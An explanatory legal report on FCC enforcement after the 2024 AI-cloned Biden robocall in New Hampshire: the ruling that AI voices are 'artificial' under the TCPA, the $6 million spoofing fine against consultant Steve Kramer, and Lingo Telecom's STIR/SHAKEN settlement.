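# FCC enforcement after the Biden deepfake robocall: the AI-voice ruling, the Kramer fine and the Lingo settlement

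## The fake Biden call and the ruling that AI voices are "artificial"

The Biden deepfake robocall was a recorded phone message in an AI-made copy of President Joe Biden's voice. It reached thousands of New Hampshire voters on Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary. The message urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and told them that voting on Tuesday "only enables the Republicans in their quest to elect Donald Trump again". Biden had no part in the call, and people who vote in the primary can still vote in November.

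The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, traced the call's origins in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it. Kramer wrote the script and on 20 January emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who ran it through voice software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to place the calls. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corp., which was under the same ownership, and Life handed the calls to phone companies that could put them on the public network. Lingo Telecom took a number of the calls, which made it their originating provider, the first phone company in a call's path. By 7:12 that evening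 9,581 calls had gone out. The caller ID on each was spoofed, or falsified, to show the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name.

The FCC formally accuses a party of breaking its rules in a notice of apparent liability, which proposes a fine and invites a written reply. If it then finds the party liable, it issues a forfeiture order for a stated amount. A company can also settle through a consent decree, accepting payment and conduct terms to end an investigation. Kramer received a notice in May 2024 and a $6 million forfeiture order in September, while Lingo signed a consent decree. Before these actions, on 8 February, the FCC released a declaratory ruling, which states how existing law applies without making a new rule. The ruling addressed whether an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer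 Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US law on robocalls.

### How the FCC read the word

The TCPA's ban has two parts, both now in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. The first forbids calls to mobile phones "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice" except in an emergency or with the prior express consent of the person called. The second forbids artificial and prerecorded voices in calls to home landlines on similar terms. The FCC has separate powers to exempt some calls from each part. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice".

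The FCC was already considering whether AI voices were "artificial" when the Biden call went out. It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023. There it said that its TCPA authority covered AI that emulates human speech and that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing ban. On 16 January 2024, five days before the New Hampshire calls, twenty-six state attorneys general urged the agency to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. No commenter opposed that reading. The commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February, twelve days after the calls, and it took effect when it was released six days later.

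The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) holds that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", whether the software imitates a real person or invents a speaker. The FCC cited Trim v. Reward Zone USA (2023), in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". It also appealed to the law's purpose. Congress had found in 1991 that people regard automated calls as a nuisance whatever their content, and a clone of a relative or another trusted person can persuade someone to do what they would otherwise refuse. The FCC's reading is hard to fault for a wholly synthetic voice, but it fits less well when someone speaks live through software that turns their voice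 into another person's, because a person is then speaking. The FCC did not address that case.

The FCC said the TCPA has no exemption for AI systems that listen and answer, rejecting an argument companies might make that such a system is equivalent to a live agent and so falls outside the law's limits on artificial voices. It relied on its 2020 ruling about soundboard software, which lets a human agent play recorded clips to the person on the line. The FCC had held that these calls were still covered by the ban despite the agent's presence. The case for exempting an AI call is even weaker, because software rather than a person chooses what to say.

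In its press release of 8 February, the FCC (2024) overstated the ruling by announcing that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls "illegal". The ruling puts AI voices under the same conditions as any other artificial or recorded voice. The caller needs consent unless an exemption applies, and must identify who is responsible for the call. Advertising and telemarketing calls must also offer a way to opt out. Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel qualified the claim in her own statement on the ruling, calling robocalls with AI voices illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". A notice at the foot of the press release identifies it as unofficial and the full text of the ruling as the official action. Even so, in October 2026 the AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) still described the ruling as outlawing robocalls made with voice-cloning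 tools.

### The ruling applied to three calls

A political call in a cloned voice to a mobile phone is unlawful if the phone's owner never agreed to receive it. The FCC's *Delivery restrictions*, as they stood on 20 July 2026 in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), exempt a few kinds of mobile call from the consent requirement: package-delivery notices, calls to arrange billing for inmates' collect calls, certain alerts from banks, and certain messages from health care providers. Political calls are not exempt, even if the message is honest, so a candidate who clones her own voice to read out polling hours needs consent just as Kramer did.

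The rules are different for home landlines, where a noncommercial call in an artificial voice needs no consent if the caller makes no more than three calls to the line in any 30 days and honors opt-out requests. The message must begin by naming the person or group responsible for it and must give a phone number for them. It must offer an automated opt-out, by voice or key press, within two seconds of the identification, and the caller must keep a do-not-call list. These were the terms in July 2026, but they may have changed, because the law firm Wiley reports a revision in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

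None of those conditions restricts voice cloning. A fake Biden message that named Kramer as the caller at the start and included a working opt-out could have gone to every landline in New Hampshire three times in a month without the recipients' consent. The real message never named Kramer, and its opt-out number belonged to the former party chair, so it broke the identification rule on any kind of line. But the gap is wide for political callers generally. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists political messages among the ordinary legal uses of robocalls. Within days of the ruling, the law firm Cooley, in *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024), doubted that it would stop political voice cloning, given the exemptions.

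The TCPA allows a cloned-voice call to a mobile phone or a landline if the person called has consented and the caller gives the required identification. Advertising and telemarketing calls generally need written consent. The person called can withdraw consent by any reasonable means, and the caller must then stop within ten business days. The TCPA doesn't require consent from the person whose voice is cloned, so a voter who signed up for a campaign's recorded messages could receive an imitation of the opposing candidate without any breach of the consent rule. Anything wrong with that call is a matter for other laws, such as those on fraud, voter intimidation and spoofing.

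### Enforcement, and calls made before the ruling

Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue under the TCPA for actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general can sue for the same amounts over a pattern of calls to their residents. At those rates, the 9,581 New Hampshire calls could in theory have led to damages of about $4.8 million, or $14.4 million if tripled. Those totals rest on the generous assumption that each call was a separate violation and that every one came before a court. The League of Women Voters brought a private suit over the calls.

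The FCC can fine callers too. It must send its notice within one year of the call. If it finds that the caller intended the violation, it has four years and can add up to $10,000 to the penalty. The FCC had already used the TCPA against deceptive election calls that did not involve AI. In 2023 it fined the political operatives John Burkman and Jacob Wohl $5,134,000 over recorded calls from 2020. According to the AP, the calls falsely warned people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection.

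States already had the right to sue under the statute, although Rosenworcel presented the ruling as a new tool for them. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described the gain more precisely when he wrote of giving them "the certainty of authority".

The ruling can probably apply to the Biden calls even though they went out 18 days before its release. An agency can normally apply a new rule only to later conduct, but an interpretation states what the statute has meant all along, and the FCC wrote that it was confirming existing law. Cooley likewise concluded that the ruling neither changed nor expanded the rules. A defendant facing a heavy penalty could still plead lack of fair warning, and could point out that in November 2023 the FCC had said only "appear to fall within".

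That defense would not have helped Kramer much, however, because his message was a recording and the statute covers any voice that is artificial *or* prerecorded. The FCC fined him under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so it never had to test its new ruling on the calls that had led it to rule so quickly.

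### How firm the ruling is now

The ruling carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. Many federal trial courts used to treat FCC readings of the TCPA as binding because the Hobbs Act requires direct challenges to FCC orders to be filed in the appeals courts within 60 days. The Supreme Court rejected that practice in June 2025 in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, a junk-fax case in which the lower courts had followed an FCC ruling that the TCPA doesn't cover faxes received through an online service. The justices held, by six votes to three, that a district court hearing an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself. The court must give the agency's view appropriate respect but may disagree with it.

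A telemarketer or campaign facing a TCPA suit can therefore argue to any district judge that the FCC misread "artificial", and two judges may disagree. The FCC's reading has a good chance of surviving because it depends more on the word's ordinary meaning than on the agency's authority. However, the judicial support the FCC cited is thin. Trim was a dispute about text messages, and the Ninth Circuit's remarks about AI voices did not affect the outcome. Many cases will never reach the question, because a judge can find that a recorded clone is "prerecorded" without deciding whether it is "artificial". A claim has to rely on "artificial" alone only when an AI agent composes its replies during the call, which is also where the live-agent argument is most tempting.

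In September 2024 the FCC published a proposed rule, also titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). According to the FCC's summary, the proposal would define AI-generated calls and set transparency requirements for AI calls and texts. It also sought comment on protecting helpful uses of the technology. The central idea was that callers should tell people when a voice is AI-generated. By July 2026 the proposal had not changed the relevant parts of the FCC's robocall rule, which still did not define an AI-generated call or require callers to disclose the use of AI in a recorded message.

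On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, petitioned the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, expressly including AI voices, without prior consent. The group did not dispute that AI voices are "artificial". In its notice inviting comments, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the FCC pointed out that the group was seeking an exemption from the statute as well as a waiver of the FCC's rule. The difference matters because the statute itself requires consent. Congress let the FCC exempt calls to mobile phones only if the person called is not charged, and subject to conditions that protect privacy. Any exemption must also limit who may call, whom they may call and how often.

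The Club for Growth offered to accept the rules that already govern noncommercial landline calls, including the limit of three calls in 30 days and the automated opt-out. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group told the FCC that "Current TCPA rules chill important political speech" and that it wanted to use AI calling tools before the November midterm elections, partly to reach voters in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, argued in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling a customer about a package.

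The comparison with deliveries is weaker than it sounds. A delivery company may call only the person receiving the package, a bank may call only a number its customer provided, and neither may use the exemption for marketing. The petition would let political callers reach voters with whom they have had no earlier dealings. The landline exemption is a better precedent, and the group is right that because of it the law treats the same message differently on a landline and a mobile phone. Political groups have already challenged the mobile-phone ban under the First Amendment, in Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020). The Supreme Court struck out an exception that Congress had made for collecting government debts but left the ban standing, so the Constitution does not obviously require what the group asks for.

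Commissioner Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active members, told the AP that the change would bring "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices. Common Cause also opposed the petition. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology acknowledged, as some critics did not, that laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. But he worried that the waiver could weaken a major deterrent to abuse just before an election, when any harm has an outsized effect. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice went beyond recorded messages and warned that AI agents talking with voters could make false promises about a candidate or give inaccurate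 information.

The AP reported on 7 October that the FCC could rule as soon as late that month. The reply period closed on 19 October, and The Dispute Index still listed the petition as pending the next day. The midterms followed on 3 November. No decision seems to have come by early December, which leaves the consent requirement for political calls to mobile phones in place.

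## How the FCC reached a $6 million fine against Steve Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer for the false number on the caller ID, not for the cloned voice. When it proposed the fine, the FCC (2024) mentioned the deepfake in the headline of its press release but "apparent spoofing violations" only in the text. Halm, Nelson and Kuka (2024), in *Two FCC actions on AI*, pointed out that the FCC had not concluded that the calls broke the TCPA. Dori (2024), in *FCC fines political consultant 6 million for AI based deepfake robocalls*, made the same point after the final order. The reason for the fine is easy to mistake partly because section 227 of the Communications Act contains both the Truth in Caller ID Act and the TCPA.

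### What the Act forbids

The U.S. Congress' *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2010) prohibits causing a caller ID service "to knowingly transmit misleading or inaccurate caller identification information" with the aim of fraud, harm or wrongful gain. Showing a false number without any of these aims is lawful. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2011) gives examples of harmless spoofing, such as a domestic violence shelter that conceals its number, or a doctor who returns a patient's call from a personal mobile phone but displays the office number.

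Kramer did not dial voters himself, so his liability depends on how the Act treats someone who hires others to call. In the statute, "knowingly" grammatically describes the caller ID service, which is usually the recipient's phone company and often cannot tell that a number is false. The FCC decided in 2011 that Congress could not have meant liability to depend on what that company knew, so it wrote its rule to require that the spoofer act knowingly. The rule also covers anyone who causes the false display "directly or indirectly", so a caller cannot escape liability by hiring a third party. TCPAWorld's *The Consequences of Spoofing* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit took a similarly broad view in June 2026, when it held the robocaller Scott Rhodes liable because the calls came from accounts and platforms associated with him, regardless of who placed them.

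### How Kramer chose the number

The FCC's forfeiture order, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), sets out the evidence of what Kramer knew. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting for a Sunday-night robocall of about 25,000 calls. The next day he sent the company a list of voters and the recording, with instructions to start at 6:15 p.m. and play the message to both people and answering machines. On Sunday he told the company which caller ID number to display.

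Kramer explained the choice in a joint interview with the FCC and the New Hampshire Department of Justice on 29 February 2024, saying, "I don't do anything by accident." He wanted an in-state number because people who see one are "more likely to pick up". He then looked through the write-in campaign's Federal Election Commission filings and took the number of its treasurer, the former party chair.

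The caller ID number was inaccurate because it belonged to someone who had nothing to do with the calls. It was also misleading because it suggested that the calls came from Biden's supporters in the state. Kramer's emails and explanations make it hard to dispute either point, or that he acted knowingly.

### Intent to defraud and to cause harm

To prove fraud at common law, a claimant must show that someone made a false statement about a material fact, knew it was false and meant to deceive, and that the victim acted on it. The FCC had to show everything except that the victim acted on the statement, because the Act punishes spoofing done with *intent* to defraud, whether or not the fraud succeeds. The FCC had taken the same view in earlier spoofing cases. It did not have to show that the call kept any voter at home, so it was no defense for Kramer to argue that the call did not suppress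 turnout because Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

The FCC identified three false statements. The call presented the voice as Biden's. It told people to "save" their vote, implying that if they voted in the primary they would lose their vote in November. It also told listeners to phone the former chair's number if they wanted no more calls, though the former chair could not remove anyone from Kramer's list. Voice Broadcasting added that instruction with Kramer's permission, but Kramer told the interviewers that supplying the former chair's number for opt-outs was "a deliberate move by me".

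The claim about November is the most debatable. Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, treated it as central to the case, describing an intent to defraud voters "by misleading them about their voting rights". But the script does not contain an explicit statement that a person can vote only once, and a defender could read "save your vote" as bad tactical advice. The false voice is much harder to explain away. Kramer knew who was really calling, and he wrote the script himself, including "malarkey" because, he said in the interview, Biden's "signature catchphrase" gets people's attention.

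The FCC also found that Kramer intended to cause harm, both to voters and to the former chair. "Harm" is a broad term under the 2011 rules and includes emotional harm and harassment. At about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the robocalls were scheduled to start, the former chair got a call from a man returning a call that the former chair had never made. Ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers came in by about 8 p.m. The former chair left dinner to deal with them and spent the next day correcting the message for as many voters as possible. Kramer had expected people to call back. He said in the interview that automated calls always bring a response, and that for an ordinary campaign he asks for a line that won't get tied up. The intent to harm the former chair is probably the FCC's strongest finding, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the script or on whether Kramer wanted people to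 miss the primary.

### Kramer's motive

Kramer says he staged the call to provoke regulation of AI. He gave his account to the AP in February 2024, after the magician had taken the story to NBC News. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reports that he had worried since the 2022 midterms that campaigns would put AI to harmful use. Frustrated with slow regulators, he made a New Year's resolution to act. He chose the Sunday before the primary because even people uninterested in politics would be paying some attention. He estimated that about $500 had produced $5 million worth of media coverage. "Maybe I'm a villain today," he said, but he thought the country would be better for it. At his criminal trial in 2025, he recalled thinking of the plan as "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

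Some of the evidence supports his account. He told investigators that he picked the former chair partly for that person's media contacts, and that he knew the former chair "would blow it up". He told the AP he had meant to stay quiet only until after the South Carolina primary in late February. Other evidence fits less well. The morning after the calls, he texted the magician "shhhhhhh" with a link to a news story. The magician says Kramer also told him that nobody could trace a spoofed call, and asked him to delete their emails. Someone who planned to own up in a few weeks might want to control the timing, but would have less reason to have the emails deleted.

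Even if Kramer's account is entirely true, it does not rebut the charge that he intended to deceive, because the stunt could alarm the country only if voters believed the voice was Biden's. In a radio interview, he compared himself to someone who works for a security agency and slips through airport screening to expose its flaws. Unlike that tester, who has the agency's permission, Kramer had none from Biden or the former chair. He also fooled voters rather than the regulators he wanted to embarrass.

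Kramer's desire for headlines somewhat weakens the FCC's further claim that he meant to deprive people of their vote, because he needed voters to believe the call but not to stay home. The FCC inferred that intent from the script, which told people not to vote, and from his later remarks about people who felt "disenfranchised". A judge or jury could reject the inference and still find him liable, since the Act requires only one kind of bad intent and the trouble he caused the former chair would be enough.

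### The cloned voice, and the same call from Kramer's own number

The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent and as a reason for a higher penalty. It wrote that a spoofing violation doesn't depend on what the call says, but that a cloned voice combined with a false number may help to show what the caller intended. It also wrote that Kramer's misuse of AI "warrants an increased penalty as a matter of justice", but it gave no separate dollar figure for the cloned voice. Kramer would have been just as liable if he had hired a human impressionist to read the same script, and the fine might have been the same.

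If Kramer had sent the AI recording from his own number, the FCC could not have fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act. It had explained in 2011 that a person with bad intent violates the Act only by manipulating caller ID to further the scheme. The FCC supposed that Kramer used someone else's number because his own would have spoiled the plan. This seems overstated, because few voters would have recognized his number and they would still have heard Biden's voice.

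The case against Rhodes shows that a caller's right to use a phone number can substantially reduce a fine. In 2018 he sent thousands of recorded calls to places facing elections or public controversies, including one set that purported to come from Oprah Winfrey. The FCC proposed to fine him $12,910,000 for 6,455 calls. In its final order, *In the Matter of Scott Rhodes* (2021), it took off $2,992,000 because he had persuaded the commissioners that he had the right to use one of the phone numbers. The reduction equals $2,000 for each of 1,496 calls, the same number he made in his campaign about Senator Dianne Feinstein's primary in California. The phone number had a San Francisco area code, although the FCC described Rhodes as an Idaho resident at the time. A consultant who legitimately acquired a New Hampshire number and played a fake Biden message from it would therefore have a good defense.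 The FCC could reply that the area code itself was misleading, as it found in Kramer's case, but in that case the number belonged to somebody else.

Other laws would still apply to a call from Kramer's own number. The TCPA's consent and identification rules do not depend on spoofing, and the League of Women Voters won its private suit against Kramer partly under that law. A federal court also entered judgment under the Voting Rights Act and two state laws, but by default, because Kramer never appeared in court. The FCC did not explain why it left the TCPA out of its case. The spoofing charge was probably simpler to prove, since investigators only had to check which number each call displayed. For a TCPA charge, they would have had to separate mobile phones from landlines and address consent.

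### How the FCC calculated $6 million

The FCC started from $1,000 for each unlawful call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases. It doubled that to $2,000 because Kramer had caused substantial harm, acted intentionally and behaved egregiously, and it counted his lack of remorse as part of the egregious conduct. It then multiplied the $2,000 by 3,000 calls that its staff had verified, for a total of $6 million. The legal maximum was much higher, at $14,067 per violation. Congress had set it at $10,000 in 2010, and an inflation adjustment raised it to $14,067 six days before the New Hampshire calls.

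| Basis | Calls | Amount per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine imposed | 3,000 | $2,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Every call at the same rate | 9,581 | $2,000 | $19,162,000 |
| Verified calls at the legal maximum | 3,000 | $14,067 | $42,201,000 |

The doubling arguably counts intent twice, since violating the Act already requires bad intent. But it matches earlier practice. The FCC also fined Rhodes $2,000 a call, and TCPAWorld reports that the appeals court rejected his claim that the $9,918,000 total was unconstitutionally excessive. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Scott Rhodes* (2026) is an unpublished memorandum, so it supports the Kramer figure but is not binding precedent.

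The FCC said it counted only verified calls because checking every call can take a long time, and a fine based on part of a large campaign can be big enough to punish and deter. These reasons are strongest when the calls run into the millions. Manatt's *FCC’s Record $120M Spoofing Forfeiture Final* describes the case of Adrian Abramovich, in which the FCC checked 80,000 of about 96.8 million calls. The $120 million fine came to $1,500 for each call checked. At that rate, the fine for the whole campaign would have been about $145 billion.

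Kramer's campaign was much smaller. Life Corp. had already confirmed that all 9,581 calls displayed the same false number, so the FCC could probably have counted every one. By stopping at 3,000, it in effect chose the size of the fine, which came to about $626 for each call made.

### From notice to order

All five commissioners approved the notice of apparent liability, which the FCC adopted on 23 May 2024 and released the next day. The notice capped the eventual fine at $6 million because the FCC may not impose more than it has proposed. Kramer confirmed by email on 24 May that he had received the notice but never sent a substantive reply.

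Kramer's failure to respond may have cost him money, since Rhodes had saved almost $3 million by responding. The FCC must also consider a person's ability to pay, and Kramer gave it no information about his. He did not offer his motive as a defense either, so the FCC knew of it only from his interviews, and it treated the lack of regret he showed there as a reason to increase the penalty.

Because Kramer did not reply to the notice, the FCC saw no reason to reduce the amount. It adopted the forfeiture order on 26 September. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented, although he had approved the notice. The FCC released the order on 30 September and gave Kramer 30 days to pay.

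## Lingo Telecom's settlement and the duty to vouch for caller ID

Kramer supplied the false caller ID number, and Lingo Telecom vouched for it. Lingo put 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls onto the public network and signed each one as if it had checked the caller's right to use the number. The FCC proposed to fine the company $2 million over those signatures and later settled for $1 million. Lingo had no part in making the recording, although a law-firm summary, Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*, attributes the AI voice to the company.

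### How phone companies sign caller ID

STIR/SHAKEN is the name for technical standards that let phone companies digitally sign caller ID information, so that the company receiving the call can check who vouched for it. Congress required its use in the TRACED Act of 2019, and the FCC's main deadline was 30 June 2021. It works only on networks that carry calls by internet protocol.

The originating provider first decides what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number, and expresses this as an attestation of A, B or C. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the provider then puts the attestation, the caller ID number, its own name and its digital signature into an encrypted token, which travels with the message that sets up the call. Any companies in between pass the token along. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to read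 the token and check the signature. It can then weigh the attestation with other information when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. To sign calls, a provider needs a digital certificate from an industry-run system that confirms its identity.

A provider that signs a call at level A claims that it put the call onto the network, has a direct relationship with the customer and can identify them, and has verified the customer's link to the number. Level B is for a provider that put the call onto the network and can identify the customer but has not verified that link. Level C is for a provider with no relationship to the caller, such as one that receives a call from abroad and passes it into the US network.

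An attestation doesn't show whether a voice is real, because the provider signs the call while setting it up, before there is any audio. Level A doesn't mean that the caller is honest, either. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number directly from Lingo and played the fake Biden message from it, Lingo could correctly have signed the call at level A. A valid signature proves which provider made the claim about the number, but the claim may still be false.

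### Tracing the calls to Lingo

Investigators found Lingo through a traceback, in which each phone company that handled a call names the company it came from until the trail reaches the first one. The Industry Traceback Group, which belongs to the trade association USTelecom, conducts tracebacks under the TRACED Act. To support its finding that Lingo was the originating provider, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) cites the group's subpoena response, dated ten days after the calls. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. An incorrect attestation does not hide the signer from a traceback, because the token still carries the signer's name.

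On 6 February 2024 the FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it "immediately stop supporting unlawful robocall traffic on its networks", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *FCC Issues Cease-and-Desist Letter Regarding Robocalls Made Before New Hampshire Primary* (2024). The bureau also issued a public notice to every US phone company that day. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024), other companies could block Lingo's calls or refuse its traffic if Lingo did not curb illegal calls within 48 hours, or if within 14 days it had no effective measures to keep new and renewing customers from making them. Before blocking Lingo, a company had to tell the FCC and briefly explain why.

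Chairwoman Rosenworcel later said that the FCC had told other carriers to "go ahead and stop carrying this traffic", which makes conditional permission sound like an instruction. The FCC's press release, reprinted in Telecompetitor's *FCC Demands Entity Behind N.H. Robocalls Stop Illegal Effort* (2024), "strongly encourages" other providers to refuse suspicious traffic from Lingo and warns that the FCC could later require blocking. That is a serious threat to a phone company because its customers can reach few people if other networks refuse its calls.

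The letter came too late to affect the calls. According to Tech Brew (2024), New Hampshire's attorney general said that Lingo had suspended service to Life once it learned of the investigation. Lingo answered the FCC on 7 February and again on 20 February, when it described the steps it was taking against robocalls.

### The case for a $2 million fine

The FCC adopted its notice against Lingo on 23 May 2024, the same day as the one against Kramer. In its press release, the FCC (2024) called the action "first-of-its-kind". It accused Lingo of breaching section 64.6301(a) of its rules, which requires phone companies to "fully implement" STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. It did not accuse Lingo of spoofing or of breaking the TCPA.

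Lingo had installed the system, but the FCC reasoned that full implementation also means following the industry's technical standards, which allow level A only if the provider has "established a verified association" between the customer and the number. Because Lingo signed at level A without doing so, the FCC concluded that it had not fully implemented the system for those calls.

Lingo had relied on a one-page form dated 2 July 2021, two days after the STIR/SHAKEN deadline. In the form, which Lingo drafted, Life certified that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers it used. Under Lingo's policy, this certification was enough for Life's calls to get level A, even when other phone companies had assigned the numbers. The form did not include the former party chair's number, which Kramer chose two and a half years later. Lingo never checked whether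 Life had the right to use that number, and Life did not.

Lingo also changed its explanation. On 20 February it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at level A. On 27 March it said that it had verified ownership of the number through its contract with Life. The FCC wrote that it was still unclear which account was accurate, but that Lingo had apparently broken the rule either way.

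No earlier case had set a fine for a false attestation, so the FCC used the $1,000 per call that it applies to spoofing, because an A-level attestation on a spoofed call makes the false number more credible. It multiplied that figure by the 2,000 calls its staff had verified and made no adjustment, for a total of $2 million. The legal maximum was $24,496 per violation, or almost $49 million for the same calls. At $1,000 per call, all 3,978 calls would have come to $3,978,000.

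Even 3,978 may be too low, because on 15 May, shortly before the FCC released the notice, Lingo reported signing 13,235 calls from Life at level A with the same caller ID number. That is more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported, perhaps because Lingo counted attempts that did not connect. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of the calculation.

### The same calls at level B

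The New Hampshire calls should have carried level B. Lingo put them onto the network and could identify Life, its customer for 16 years, but it had not verified Life's link to the number. Level C would also have been wrong, because Lingo had a relationship with its customer. In 2026 the FCC cited Lingo as an example of a common situation in which one company assigns a number and another places the call. According to an industry technical report the FCC quoted, such calls would normally receive level B.

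If Lingo had signed the calls with level B instead of level A, voters might have noticed no difference, because their phones would have displayed the same number and anyone who answered would have heard the same voice. Level B is not an instruction to block a call, and a call that carries it may be lawful. The difference would have come earlier, in the filters that the voters' phone companies use. The FCC argued that level A made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged as suspicious. That is plausible, but the FCC did not estimate how many calls level B would have stopped. It attributed only 3,978 of the 9,581 calls to Lingo, and a change in Lingo's signatures could not have affected the other 5,603.

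The FCC wrote that if Lingo had properly checked its customers, it "would have likely discovered the hoax". Elsewhere in the notice, the FCC made a weaker claim that is easier to defend, that reasonable checks "could have potentially limited the consequences". Checking the number would have shown that it belonged to someone unconnected with Life, but would not have revealed that the voice was fake. Lingo could then have signed the calls at level B and carried them anyway. To stop them, it would have had to ask why its customer wanted to display a stranger's number, and refuse the calls if the answer was unsatisfactory.

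### Lingo's defense and the objection from two commissioners

Lingo argued that Life's certification was enough to establish a verified association with the numbers Life used. The industry standard gave this argument some support, since it lists a "business agreement" among the ways a provider can satisfy itself that a customer may use a number, including one from another phone company. The FCC replied that a provider cannot meet its duty with a "generic, blanket, check-the-box 'agreement'" that leaves all the checking to the customer.

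Two of the five commissioners concurred in the notice but objected to how the FCC had reached it. Simington (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, wrote that Lingo's defense was not unreasonable "because the FCC has never required a higher standard". He thought Lingo had probably complied with industry standards, and he called the notice "back-door rulemaking through enforcement". He pointed out that other phone companies could not tell from it what their contracts should now contain or whether they too faced fines of $1,000 a call. He accepted that an urgent case might justify such a step but wanted the FCC to begin writing proper rules immediately. Commissioner Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, raised a similar concern about penalizing companies that had tried to comply in good faith.

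Commissioner Geoffrey Starks took a harder view, writing in his statement that Lingo had "rubber stamped" the calls and should have known that Life had no connection with the number (Starks, 2024).

Starks has the better reading of the standard, because level A requires a verified link between the customer and the number used for the call, and a form that lists no numbers cannot establish that link. Simington's point about fair warning is stronger than his defense of Lingo's method. Under the 2022 version of the standard, what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number is "up to service provider policy." In 2026 the FCC itself blamed improper attestations partly on a lack of detail about which practices are allowed. A court might have agreed with the FCC about the form but hesitated to uphold the penalty. Lingo settled before the FCC reached a final decision.

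### What Lingo agreed to

The Enforcement Bureau approved the consent decree on 21 August 2024. The $1 million penalty was half the amount the FCC had proposed, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). Under the terms in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo was to pay $100,000 within 30 days and the rest in three installments of $300,000 over the following year. It gave up the right to challenge the decree and, if the government sued to enforce it, any right to a trial de novo, in which a court would decide the facts and the law afresh.

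Lingo admitted that it had signed 3,978 calls at level A and had taken no steps to check the number beyond those it described to the FCC, but it did not admit breaking the rule. The admission applies only to the decree and to civil enforcement by the FCC. This limit mattered because Lingo was also a defendant in the League of Women Voters' private suit. In 2026 the FCC cited the decree as "finding" that Lingo had assigned the wrong level, but the decree contains no such finding.

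The agreed facts are also more favorable to Lingo than those in the notice, where the FCC wrote that Lingo relied solely on Life's form. The decree adds that Lingo had researched Life in the past and considered the pattern of Life's calls over 16 years, though neither could show who owned the number that Kramer picked.

The rest of the decree is a compliance plan, which the FCC called the first of its kind in a press release reprinted in Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* (2024). Phone companies already had a general duty to know their customers, and the FCC let them choose how to meet it, but the decree is much more specific.

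| Subject | General rules in August 2024 | Lingo's decree |
|---|---|---|
| Level A | Any number whose link to the customer the provider has verified, including numbers from other companies | Only numbers that Lingo itself provided to the calling party |
| Business customers | "Affirmative, effective measures" to know customers and keep illegal calls off the network | For buyers of internet-based phone lines: records proving legal name, place of formation, address and phone number; recent proof of good standing; evidence of real business activity; no final ruling against them over robocalls |
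| Companies that pass calls to Lingo | Reasonable and effective steps to ensure that they do not send a high volume of illegal calls | The same information as for business customers, a current filing in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and confirmation that they answered traceback requests on time over the past year |

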